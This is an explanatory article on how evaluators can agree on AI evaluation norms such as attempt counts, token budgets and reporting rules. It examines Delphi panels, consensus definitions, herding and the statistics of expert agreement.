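# Consensus methods for fast-moving technical standards and AI evaluation norms

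## What are AI evaluation norms, and why is it hard to agree on them quickly?

AI evaluation norms are shared rules or expectations about how to test AI systems, score them and report the results. Some norms appear in standards, which are documents that recognised bodies such as ISO or the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issue after a defined procedure. Most exist only as laboratory habits, default settings in testing software, or guidance from government institutes. These norms matter because companies and regulators rely on test results to judge whether a model is safe to release, and two competent evaluators who test the same model under different rules can report opposite results.

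An evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and grades the results. In a software task, for example, the evaluator picks a bug that volunteers have already fixed in an open-source project. The model gets a prompt describing the bug, a copy of the code from before the fix, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A model that works like this, choosing each step based on the last, is called an AI agent. When the agent stops, a grader checks its work. Here the grader is a program that runs the project's own tests, but for other tasks it may be a human expert or a second model. The score is the share of tasks the agent passed.

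A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that many evaluators reuse to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks of the kind just described. A benchmark becomes saturated when the leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. One cybersecurity suite from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to saturation in 2026, when two new models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks.

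Before measuring a model's abilities, an evaluator has to get it to perform well by rewording prompts, supplying better tools or allowing more reasoning, which is called elicitation. Too little elicitation hides abilities, while tuning the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score can overstate them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, recommends tuning on one portion of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and taking the reported score only from the rest.

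### How many attempts, and how much computing?

An evaluator must choose how many attempts and how large a computing budget to allow an AI agent before reporting that it failed a software task, and these choices can decide the result.

Two evaluators can test the same agent on the same bug and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 20% chance of fixing the bug on each independent try. Evaluator A allows one attempt, so A has an 80% chance of reporting that the agent cannot fix the bug. Evaluator B allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. All ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so B has about an 89% chance of reporting that the agent can fix it.

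An agent with success chance *p* per attempt succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Evaluators call this pass@k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* pairs it with pass^k, the probability *p*^*k* that every attempt succeeds. Pass^k suits a customer-facing agent that has to work each time. The agent in the example has a pass^k of 4% over two attempts.

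Results also depend on the budget for each attempt, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose the agent needs at least 5 million tokens to fix this bug because it has to read a lot of code first. Evaluator C allows ten attempts, as B does, but stops each one at 2 million. All of C's attempts will fail, even if it allows a hundred.

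| Evaluator | Attempts | Token limit per attempt | Chance of reporting the task as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 million | 20% |
| B | 10 | 10 million | 89% |
| C | 10 | 2 million | 0% |

Effects measured on real benchmarks are smaller than this, but still large enough to reorder a ranking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. By the end, the share of tasks solved was 14.4 percentage points higher than after the first submissions on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and 10.4 points higher on TerminalBench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. A jump from 20% to 89% is unlikely across a whole benchmark, because a benchmark includes tasks that an agent nearly always solves and tasks that it never solves, and extra tries help with neither.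 Successive submissions are also not independent, since each builds on the last.

The evidence on token budgets is harder to interpret. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks from raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million. Yet McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro by going from 16 million tokens, the top of the range in published tests, to 30 million. These results are compatible if most of the gain on software tasks comes below the budgets that the more generous evaluators already allow. Some models also stop benefiting early. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling a 2.5-million-token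 limit barely changed one model's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark.

A limit that looks ample can also end up determining the result. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) set its limits from pilot runs. On most kinds of task they were sufficient, and the agent submitted an answer in 389 of 399 attempts. On code-repair tasks, however, about two thirds of attempts hit a limit before the agent submitted an answer. Failing because of a limit is weak evidence about what the agent can do.

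The grading method also affects the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers, people who can accept or reject changes to an open-source project, to review 296 fixes by AI agents. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated grader's, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human fixes that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the gap concerns what "solved" means more than what agents can do. Automated tests also contain errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct fixes and others because they accept incomplete ones.

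### Four kinds of norm

Evaluators would need four kinds of norm to end the disagreement between A, B and C, and expert agreement carries more authority for some kinds than for others.

Evaluators need **shared terms** before they can agree on other norms. McFadyen and colleagues count a second submission as part of the same attempt as the first, but in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software benchmark that reports success within one attempt and within three, every attempt is a fresh run. Evaluators also use "benchmark" differently. Some use it for a single test and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise, while others do not. Terms are conventions, so no experiment can show which meaning of "attempt" is correct. A definition works if people use it the same way.

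**Reporting requirements** settle what an evaluator must disclose, such as the number of attempts and the token limit. Current practice is poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model-and-test combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. What a reader needs to repeat a test is mainly a question of fact, but values matter when disclosure has a downside, for example when publishing the method would help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

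**Test procedures** specify how to run an evaluation, including the number of attempts, the budget and the grader. These rest mostly on facts, because evaluators can try two procedures and see what each one misses. But someone still has to decide how much testing is enough. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much evaluation EU law can demand of AI companies, and conclude that weighing what a test reveals against the burden it imposes takes "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

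**Thresholds that trigger action** attach a consequence to an evaluation result. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that use them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives pausing deployment and tightening information security as examples of responses to crossing a threshold. Other industries express thresholds as risks of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk, so their thresholds are less closely tied to particular harms. No single accepted set of thresholds existed as of January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

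Thresholds rest mainly on values, as the bug-fixing example shows. If the agent's true success rate were 20%, it would fail fourteen independent attempts in a row less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees fourteen failures can fairly rule that rate out. Ruling out a 5% success rate with the same confidence takes 59 straight failures. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but whether a 5% success rate is worth ruling out depends on values. AISI paid about $10 for an average run under its 50-million-token limit, so 59 runs would cost about $590 for one task. That would be a waste of money if the worst outcome were an unfixed bug, but cheap if the task were breaking into a hospital's network, since an attacker who fails can try again.

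Expert agreement on a matter of fact is evidence that a later experiment may overturn, whereas expert agreement on how much risk the public should bear shows only what those experts would accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, concludes that engineers cannot set acceptable failure rates and that companies should not set their own. It credits expert consensus with producing the aviation figure, but adds that many new uses of AI have no accident record to reason from and no existing public agreement about what to tolerate.

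The two sorts of question are also hard to separate. AISI points out that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. So a group that sets a threshold without setting a token budget leaves much of the decision to whoever runs the test.

### Why evaluators seek agreement, and what it costs

The most obvious reason to agree on norms is to make results comparable. A few points often separate the top models on a public leaderboard, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 6-point gap on TerminalBench that came from hardware limits alone, with the same model and the same tasks. Regulators also need agreed norms to interpret results. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models for systemic risks, and officials need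 to know whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it was tested on a small budget. Mougan and colleagues warn that regulators without agreed methods may demand too little or too much.

Norms also need legitimacy, because people who had no part in writing a rule have less reason to accept it, especially when the rule rests on values. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, a seemingly technical subject, civil rights groups responded with the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

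Speed, broad participation and quality are hard to achieve together. OpenAI acted quickly and alone when it encouraged other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation because of an audit in which five engineers reviewed each suspect task. Such checks catch errors but take time, and in eight months the best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. NIST took public comments on the draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for 60 days. That is a short period for an organisation without evaluation specialists, though official bodies often move far more slowly.

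Wide agreement also tends to settle on points that nobody disputes. The International Network's members agreed in 2025 that evaluations need clear objectives and that evaluators should describe their methods. Their summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists as unresolved what evaluators with limited money should prioritise, including in elicitation. Evaluators A, B and C could all accept the agreed principles and still disagree about the bug.

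### Three ways of reaching agreement

Delphi panels, rough consensus and open-source governance are ways to agree without the full process of setting a formal standard. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For the software task, a panel might produce a figure for the number of attempts, along with a measure of how much its members still disagree.

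Working groups at the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair may declare rough consensus once the group has properly considered and answered an objection, even if the objector is still unhappy, because requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person stop the work.

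Open-source projects set many of their norms in code that anyone can read and copy. Maintainers decide which changes go in, often by lazy consensus, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time. An evaluator who downloads shared testing software and keeps its default settings adopts the maintainers' choices about attempts and limits, perhaps without noticing there was a choice.

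## How does a Delphi panel reach an agreed answer?

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. Around 1950, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his assistant Norman Dalkey wanted to estimate how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, which no experiment could determine. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The seven experts answered anonymously, and their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

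RAND's 1951 report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave a public account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describing the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experiment produced something close to agreement, but it could not show that the final range was right because nobody had a true figure to compare it with. Researchers had to test on other subjects whether converging makes a panel more accurate.

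Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to senior colleagues, and someone who has taken a position aloud may not want to abandon it in front of everyone. On an anonymous questionnaire, panelists can change their answers without embarrassment. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists anonymity as one of the method's three basic features, along with feedback between rounds and a group answer expressed as a statistic.

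The panel's answer is usually the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Dalkey, in *Delphi*, did not seek unanimity and treated a spread of opinion in the final round as normal. Many later studies, especially in medicine, need a yes or no on each proposal, so their organisers add a rule for deciding when the panel has agreed. That rule causes much of the difficulty with the method.

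### Running a study step by step

Evaluators A, B and C reached different verdicts on the same agent because they allowed it different numbers of attempts and different token limits. Suppose a government institute gives their dispute to a Delphi panel.

The organisers first decide who should be on the panel. Here they would want people who run agent evaluations, engineers who build agents, and probably someone who has to act on the results, such as a regulator. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), a study about medical AI that screens patients without specialist oversight, the organisers listed the fields they needed, ranked candidates in each by criteria such as experience and publications, and sent 24 invitations, which 14 people accepted.

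The organisers next prepare the items, which are the questions or statements that the panel will judge. They can draft items from published work, or ask open questions in the first round and turn the replies into statements, as in the clinical trials study. Suppose the institute asks its 20 experts directly: "How many independent attempts should an evaluator allow before reporting that an agent cannot fix a bug?"

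In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. For example, the answers might range from 1 to 60, with a median of 10 and the middle half between 5 and 20. The width of that middle half, here 15, is called the interquartile range.

The organisers then send everyone the median, the interquartile range and the reasons, with the names removed. Dalkey calls this controlled feedback because the experts never write to each other and the organisers decide what they see. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), also by Olaf Helmer, describes a procedure with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer.

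The reasons are often more useful than the numbers. The expert who answered 1 might explain that a customer will give the agent only one chance. The expert who answered 60 might point out that ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 straight failures. They have answered different questions, one about how reliably the agent works and the other about whether it can do the task at all, so a median of 10 would suit neither purpose.

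Good organisers would therefore rewrite the item for round two. They might limit it to tests of an agent's capabilities, and ask how small a success rate such a test should be able to rule out. They could then calculate the number of attempts needed, which would be 29 for a rate of 10%.

The token limit needs different treatment. An expert who favours 10 million tokens may change position on learning that models in AISI's tests solved some tasks only under a higher limit. Sharing evidence like this is the best argument for including feedback. The AISI result also suggests a better item for the panel, which could consider whether evaluators should keep raising the limit until the success rate stops improving. That rule would still apply when any particular number was out of date.

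Some organisers fix the number of rounds at the start, and others continue until answers stop changing or enough items pass the test for consensus. Stopping at consensus is the riskiest choice, because an item that hovers around the pass mark will eventually pass by chance, and the organisers will stop at that round.

### When does a panel count as agreed?

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes two meanings of consensus, agreement with a statement and agreement among the experts. To test for agreement with a statement, organisers usually require a preset share of the panel, such as 75% or 80%, to choose "agree" or "strongly agree". To test for agreement among the experts, they can require a narrow interquartile range, such as no more than one point on a five-point scale.

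These tests can produce opposite results from the same ratings. Suppose the institute's 20 experts rate the statement "A capability test should allow enough attempts to rule out a 10% success rate" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight choose 3, eight choose 4 and four choose 5.

| Definition of consensus | Result for these ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
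| At least 75% choose 4 or 5 | 60% do | No consensus |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | The middle half runs from 3 to 4, a range of 1 | Consensus |

The ratings are close together, but too many are neutral for the statement to reach the 75% threshold. An organiser could truthfully report either consensus or no consensus, depending on whether they favoured the norm. If all 20 experts had chosen 3, they would have agreed perfectly without anyone supporting the statement.

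A high share of agreement can also hide firm opposition. If 17 of the 20 panellists agree and three strongly disagree, the statement passes with 85% agreement, even if those three are the only ones who have run this kind of test. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* guarded against this by requiring that more than 80% agree and fewer than 10% strongly disagree, a rule under which the statement would fail because 15% strongly disagree.

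Organisers need to define consensus before they see the ratings, because otherwise they can pick the definition that gives the verdict they prefer. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Researchers said they were assessing consensus in 98 of the studies, but they defined it in only 72 and did so in advance in only 64. Readers of about a third of the studies therefore had no assurance that the definition came before the results. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, which 25 studies used, with a median threshold of 75%.

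Other reviews report worse results. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares existing reviews and cites three in which only 43% to 47% of studies defined consensus in advance. It gives 89% for Diamond and colleagues' sample, but that figure excludes studies with no definition. Practice has since settled somewhat on percentages. Of the 287 studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 81% used percentage agreement, mostly with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. Because that review left out studies with no definition, it cannot show whether researchers still omit one. Some researchers calculate the percentage from a single point on the scale, while others add neighbouring points together.

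A separate test, stability, measures whether answers have stopped changing between rounds. If 12 of the 20 experts support the 10% statement in round two and the same 12 support it in round three, the panel is stable but has not reached 75%. Another round would probably be a waste of time, and it is more useful to publish the disagreement and the reasons for it. If support instead jumps from 10 experts to 16 in one round, the statement passes at 80%, but opinion is still moving and the organisers don't know where it will settle. A careful study therefore reports both agreement and stability, as *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a recent Norwegian protocol, plans to do.

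Totals can also hide changes of opinion. If four of 12 supporters turn neutral and four neutral experts become supporters, the total is still 12 although eight people have changed their minds. An organiser can check for this by following individuals from round to round, without revealing their names to the panel.

### Two panels on AI

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from unfair discrimination to cyberattacks. They ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 qualified raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and rated how vulnerable various groups were and how much responsibility each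 bore. Before revising their answers, experts saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. The experts did not reach consensus on these estimates. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity and report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

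They did apply a consensus rule to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to match it exactly. That share is more than 60% in the paper's methods section but more than 50% in its supplement. Consensus was reached on 81% of the judgements with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

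Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, come closer to evaluation norms. Their panel asked what goes wrong when researchers test AI that analyses video of operations. The work started in March 2023 with a survey and a workshop, after which a core team searched the literature and drew up a first list of problems. The team also used AI research tools to look for overlooked problems, and the panel checked the suggestions. Six Delphi rounds followed. In the first four, the panel settled the scope, revised the list, linked each problem to its possible consequences and approved the result. In the last two, it considered recommendations and kept only items that more than 80% agreed on.

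The panel began with 60 members and grew to 92. After about three years it had produced a catalogue of 18 pitfalls and 124 recommended practices. One pitfall is treating thousands of frames from the same operation as independent evidence, which makes results look more certain than they are. The panel recommends reporting uncertainty at the level of the patient or the procedure.

Both studies show that the rounds need not take long. Saeri and colleagues completed three in about three months, and the clinical trials study took six months for two surveys and a final online meeting. Much of the remaining time in a study goes to recruiting, drafting, analysis and publication. Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, nine months after their first round. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in less than nine months. A panel that recommended a fixed token limit at the start of such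 a period could find that limit out of date by publication, which is one reason for interest in standing panels and in panels assisted by language models.

### How organisers shape the result

The experts supply the answers, but the organisers choose the experts, write the questions and decide what the experts see between rounds. Small decisions about any of these can change the result substantially.

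A Delphi panel's result can depend on how its questions are worded. Saeri and colleagues at first planned to count a financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. Six experts who tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud objected that this was too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion. Under the original threshold, some risks would already have counted as catastrophic, and the finding about 18 of 24 risks would presumably have looked even more alarming. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could push individual risks across the 10% line.

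An item can also fail because experts read it differently. The same questionnaire covered the welfare of AI systems, but its scale of harms described only harm to people, their institutions and the environment. Some experts thought the question meant harm to AI systems, and others harm to humans, and Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main charts. The bug-fixing item has the same weakness. Without a definition of "attempt", experts may agree that "ten attempts is enough" but mean different things by it.

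Panel selection matters just as much. About 79% of the risk panel came from Europe or North America, and the authors suspect that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk worry about it more than other experts do. The panel assigned developers of general-purpose models some of the greatest responsibility for reducing the risks, but only nine of its members worked at companies building the most advanced AI. The judgement may well be correct, but a panel with 90 such employees might not have reached it. In the surgical study, 70% of the experts were based in Europe, and more than a third in Germany, where several of the lead researchers work.

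A panel can reach consensus through dropout even if nobody changes their mind. Twelve of the institute's 20 experts support the 10% statement, which is 60%. If four of the eight neutral experts lose interest and leave, the same 12 supporters make up 75% of the remaining 16, and the statement passes. Losing a fifth of a panel is common, and Saeri and colleagues lost roughly that share. Dropout has a larger effect in small panels. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, 16 experts took part in the first round and 11 in the second, so the 70% rule required only eight supporters, or half the original panel.

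Participation in the six surgical rounds was 64%, 70%, 48%, 53%, 46% and 60%. The panel approved the list of pitfalls with 98% agreement in a round that about half its members answered. In principle, an item could have survived the fifth round with the support of about 37% of the members. People who skip a round may be busy rather than opposed, but Reinke and colleagues acknowledge that uneven participation may have biased the selection. A fair report gives agreement both as a share of those who answered and as a share of the whole panel.

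Organisers also influence a panel through the feedback they give. Saeri and colleagues showed experts an AI-written summary with the full comments below it, and many readers will read only the summary. They also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This saves effort but makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so an unchanged rating is weaker evidence that the expert reconsidered the question and kept the same view.

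Early critics thought such problems invalidated the Delphi method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Organisers can reduce some of the problems Sackman objected to by publishing their items, definition of consensus and stopping rule before the first round. The review by Diamond and colleagues suggests that many still did not do this decades later. Other choices cannot be made neutrally. For example, an organiser has to decide who counts as an expert on AI agents, and another organiser would choose different people.

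### Which norms a panel can settle

Reporting requirements suit a Delphi panel best. People who run evaluations know from experience which details they have to ask for to repeat someone else's test, and most can answer in a few minutes. The institute's panel would probably agree quickly that evaluators should state the number of attempts, the token limit, and whether a second submission counts as a new attempt. An unnecessary item does little harm, and the organisers can put the experts' reasons next to each item.

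A panel is suited to choosing test procedures when nobody has run the relevant experiment. Reinke and colleagues used a panel and also ran experiments. They recalculated the results of an earlier competition between surgical AI systems with five other ways of averaging the scores, and a different system won in 80% of the rankings. They also found that treating video frames as independent made the margin of uncertainty 2 to 13 times too small, depending on the task and the measure. A reader who doubts the panel can check those calculations. Similarly, finding out whether 10 million tokens is enough requires more test runs. The panel is more useful for choosing which runs to do first, or for recommending a provisional limit until the results arrive.

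A panel can pick a definition of "attempt", but answering an anonymous questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to using that definition. Terms are more likely to be adopted when they come from a large panel whose members sign the final paper, as many of the experts in both AI studies did.

Delphi panels are least suited to setting thresholds that trigger action. Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement in their panel. Who is vulnerable to a risk is largely a factual question that better evidence could settle, while who should be responsible for it depends largely on values. The institute's 10% statement mixes the two, because the figure of 29 attempts is arithmetic but the choice of 10% is a value judgement. The people whom a wrong choice would harm may also have no seat on the panel. A panel can still give whoever sets the threshold an estimate of the danger, with the spread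 of opinion and the reasons behind it.

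## When experts converge, are they more accurate or only more alike?

Answers on a Delphi panel usually draw closer together from one round to the next, as the RAND experts' bomb estimates did. Sometimes panellists change their answers because a colleague's comment taught them something, and sometimes only to move closer to what others answered, which researchers call herding. The final figures can look identical in both cases, but agreement that comes from herding is weaker evidence. If 20 experts settled on a token limit by copying two members of the panel, an evaluator who adopts the limit is relying on two opinions.

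### Why people herd

Experts sometimes converge because they defer to status. Anonymity in a Delphi panel removes most of this deference, although panellists in a small field can sometimes guess who wrote a comment.

People can also herd when nobody intimidates them. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people who answer in turn sensibly ignore their own information. Suppose 21 experts post in turn on a public list about whether 10 million tokens is a high enough limit for testing agents on some kind of task. Each has run a small private trial, and each trial has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The first two trials happen to mislead, so the first two experts post "yes". The third expert's trial points to "no", but two trials outweigh one, so the third expert posts "yes" as well. The fourth expert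 learns nothing from that post, because the third would have written "yes" whatever the trial showed. The fourth therefore also posts "yes" regardless of their own trial, as does everyone after, and the group never learns the results of the last 19 trials.

If experts go by their own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced, the first two posts are both wrong with probability 0.3², or 9%, and both right with probability 0.7², or 49%. If they differ, they cancel out and the next two experts start again. The list therefore settles on the wrong answer 9 times out of 58, or about 16% of the time. A majority of 21 private votes would have been wrong only about 3% of the time.

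Another cause of convergence is simply that experts want to finish. A busy expert whose answer falls outside the interquartile range can move it to the edge of the range to avoid having to defend it, without changing their mind.

Panellists' own explanations suggest that they change scores partly because they reconsider and partly because they follow others. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons for changed scores from three medical panels. The most common, at 23% of those they could classify, was time to reflect. About 14% mentioned other people's scores. Some of this influence is learning, because a surgeon rating how much a side effect matters has good reason to care what patients answered. The 14% may also be too low, since people don't always notice that others have influenced them,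 and few would admit to agreeing just to finish the survey.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Agreement and accuracy are connected by an exact identity:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's mean. The identity holds because each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because differences from a mean add up to zero.

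Suppose an agent's success rate stops rising at a limit of 40 million tokens, and four experts estimate this point at 10, 20, 30 and 60 million. Their mean estimate is 30 million, which is 10 million too low. Measured in millions of tokens, the experts' squared errors average 450 and the variance of their estimates is 350. The difference, 100, is the squared error of the mean. The table shows what happens when the experts revise their estimates in different ways.

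| What the experts do | Estimates (millions) | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 10, 20, 30, 60 | 30 | 450 | 350 | 100 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 20, 25, 30, 45 | 30 | 187.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| The highest drops to 30 | 10, 20, 30, 30 | 22.5 | 375 | 68.75 | 306.25 |
| The three lowest move halfway to 60 | 35, 40, 45, 60 | 45 | 112.5 | 87.5 | 25 |

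When every expert moves halfway to the group's mean, the variance of their estimates falls by three quarters, but the mean and its error stay the same. The individual estimates are closer to the truth on average, so the experts have some reason to feel better informed, but anyone who uses the group's answer gains nothing. The median also stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it.

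The group's accuracy changes only when some people move more than others. If the expert who said 60 million tells the rest about AISI's tests with higher limits and they raise their estimates, the group's squared error falls to 25. If the same expert gives in to the majority instead, the error triples. The variance is 87.5 both when everyone drifts to the middle and when the other three learn from the expert, so an organiser who looks only at the spread cannot tell whether accuracy improved.

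An expert who drops out can do the same damage as one who gives in. If the expert who said 60 leaves, the mean falls to 20 and its squared error rises to 400, even though the remaining answers look close together.

### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Experts can be too alike even before they see each other's answers. AI evaluators read the same papers and run the same benchmarks, so they tend to err in the same direction. Averaging their answers reduces the errors peculiar to each person but not the errors they share. Statisticians describe how closely the errors are related with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when every expert makes the same error. If every pair among *n* equally reliable experts has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts.

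If ρ is 0.1, the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues asked about AI risks are equivalent to about 10 independent experts. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value could be higher or lower. At any fixed ρ, the effective panel size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people join. The smallest group that rated a single risk had 34 experts and the largest had 163, equivalent at the same ρ to about 8 and 9.5 independent experts.

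Ordinary margins of error do not capture bias that experts share. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. It would be no wider if all of them leaned too far in the same direction, which is a concern for a panel of volunteers.

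Organisers therefore gain more from a varied panel than from a larger one. At a ρ of 0.1, doubling a panel from 20 to 40 people raises its effective size from 6.9 to 8.2. Keeping 20 people but choosing them from more varied backgrounds, so that ρ falls to 0.05, raises it to 10.3.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can test whether convergence improves accuracy by asking questions whose answers they already know or will soon find out. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments done up to that time. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with groups that simply met and talked, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

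These results suggest that Delphi rounds do more than make people's answers alike. But a count of wins doesn't show how large each win was, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods. An unsigned blog summary of their review, *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), compares Delphi with the Nominal Group Technique, in which people write down their ideas alone before discussing them. Delphi was more accurate in one study and less accurate in two, and three found no notable difference.

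In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) isolated the effect of seeing other people's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between attempts, students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's answers for two, and neither for the other two.

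Students who saw others' answers converged strongly, but their groups' collective error hardly fell. The truth also tended to lie further from the middle of the groups' estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored this from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle answers, down to 0, when it lay outside all 12, and social influence lowered the score by about one point. The students nevertheless grew more confident. A government that consulted such a group would see a narrow range of answers from confident advisers, but would be worse placed to guess where the truth lay than if it had collected only their first answers.

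Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that exchanging estimates made groups more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone has roughly equal influence, and less accurate in centralised ones, where a few people's answers carry much further. They randomly assigned online participants to one of these two network types or a control group, and had them estimate quantities such as the calories in food. The token example suggests that the difference arises because a group improves if people near the truth keep their estimates while others move towards them, which is more likely when those who know more are also harder to sway. If everybody watches one prominent person, the result depends on whether that person happens to be right.

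The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. The Zurich groups did become slightly more accurate, mainly when students saw an average, and Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the guesses, most of which were too low while a few were enormous. First guesses at the number of murders had a median of 170 and a mean of 838, against a true figure of 198. Students saw the mean, which pulled their low guesses up towards the truth. On other questions, seeing the mean could have pulled guesses away from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* makes the general point that whether influence helps depends on how the first answers are spread.

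This matters when organisers choose which summary to show a panel. Estimates of how many attempts an agent needs are also likely to be lopsided, with most answers near 10 and a few at 60 or more, so a mean would mislead the panel more than a median.

### From student guesses to expert judgement

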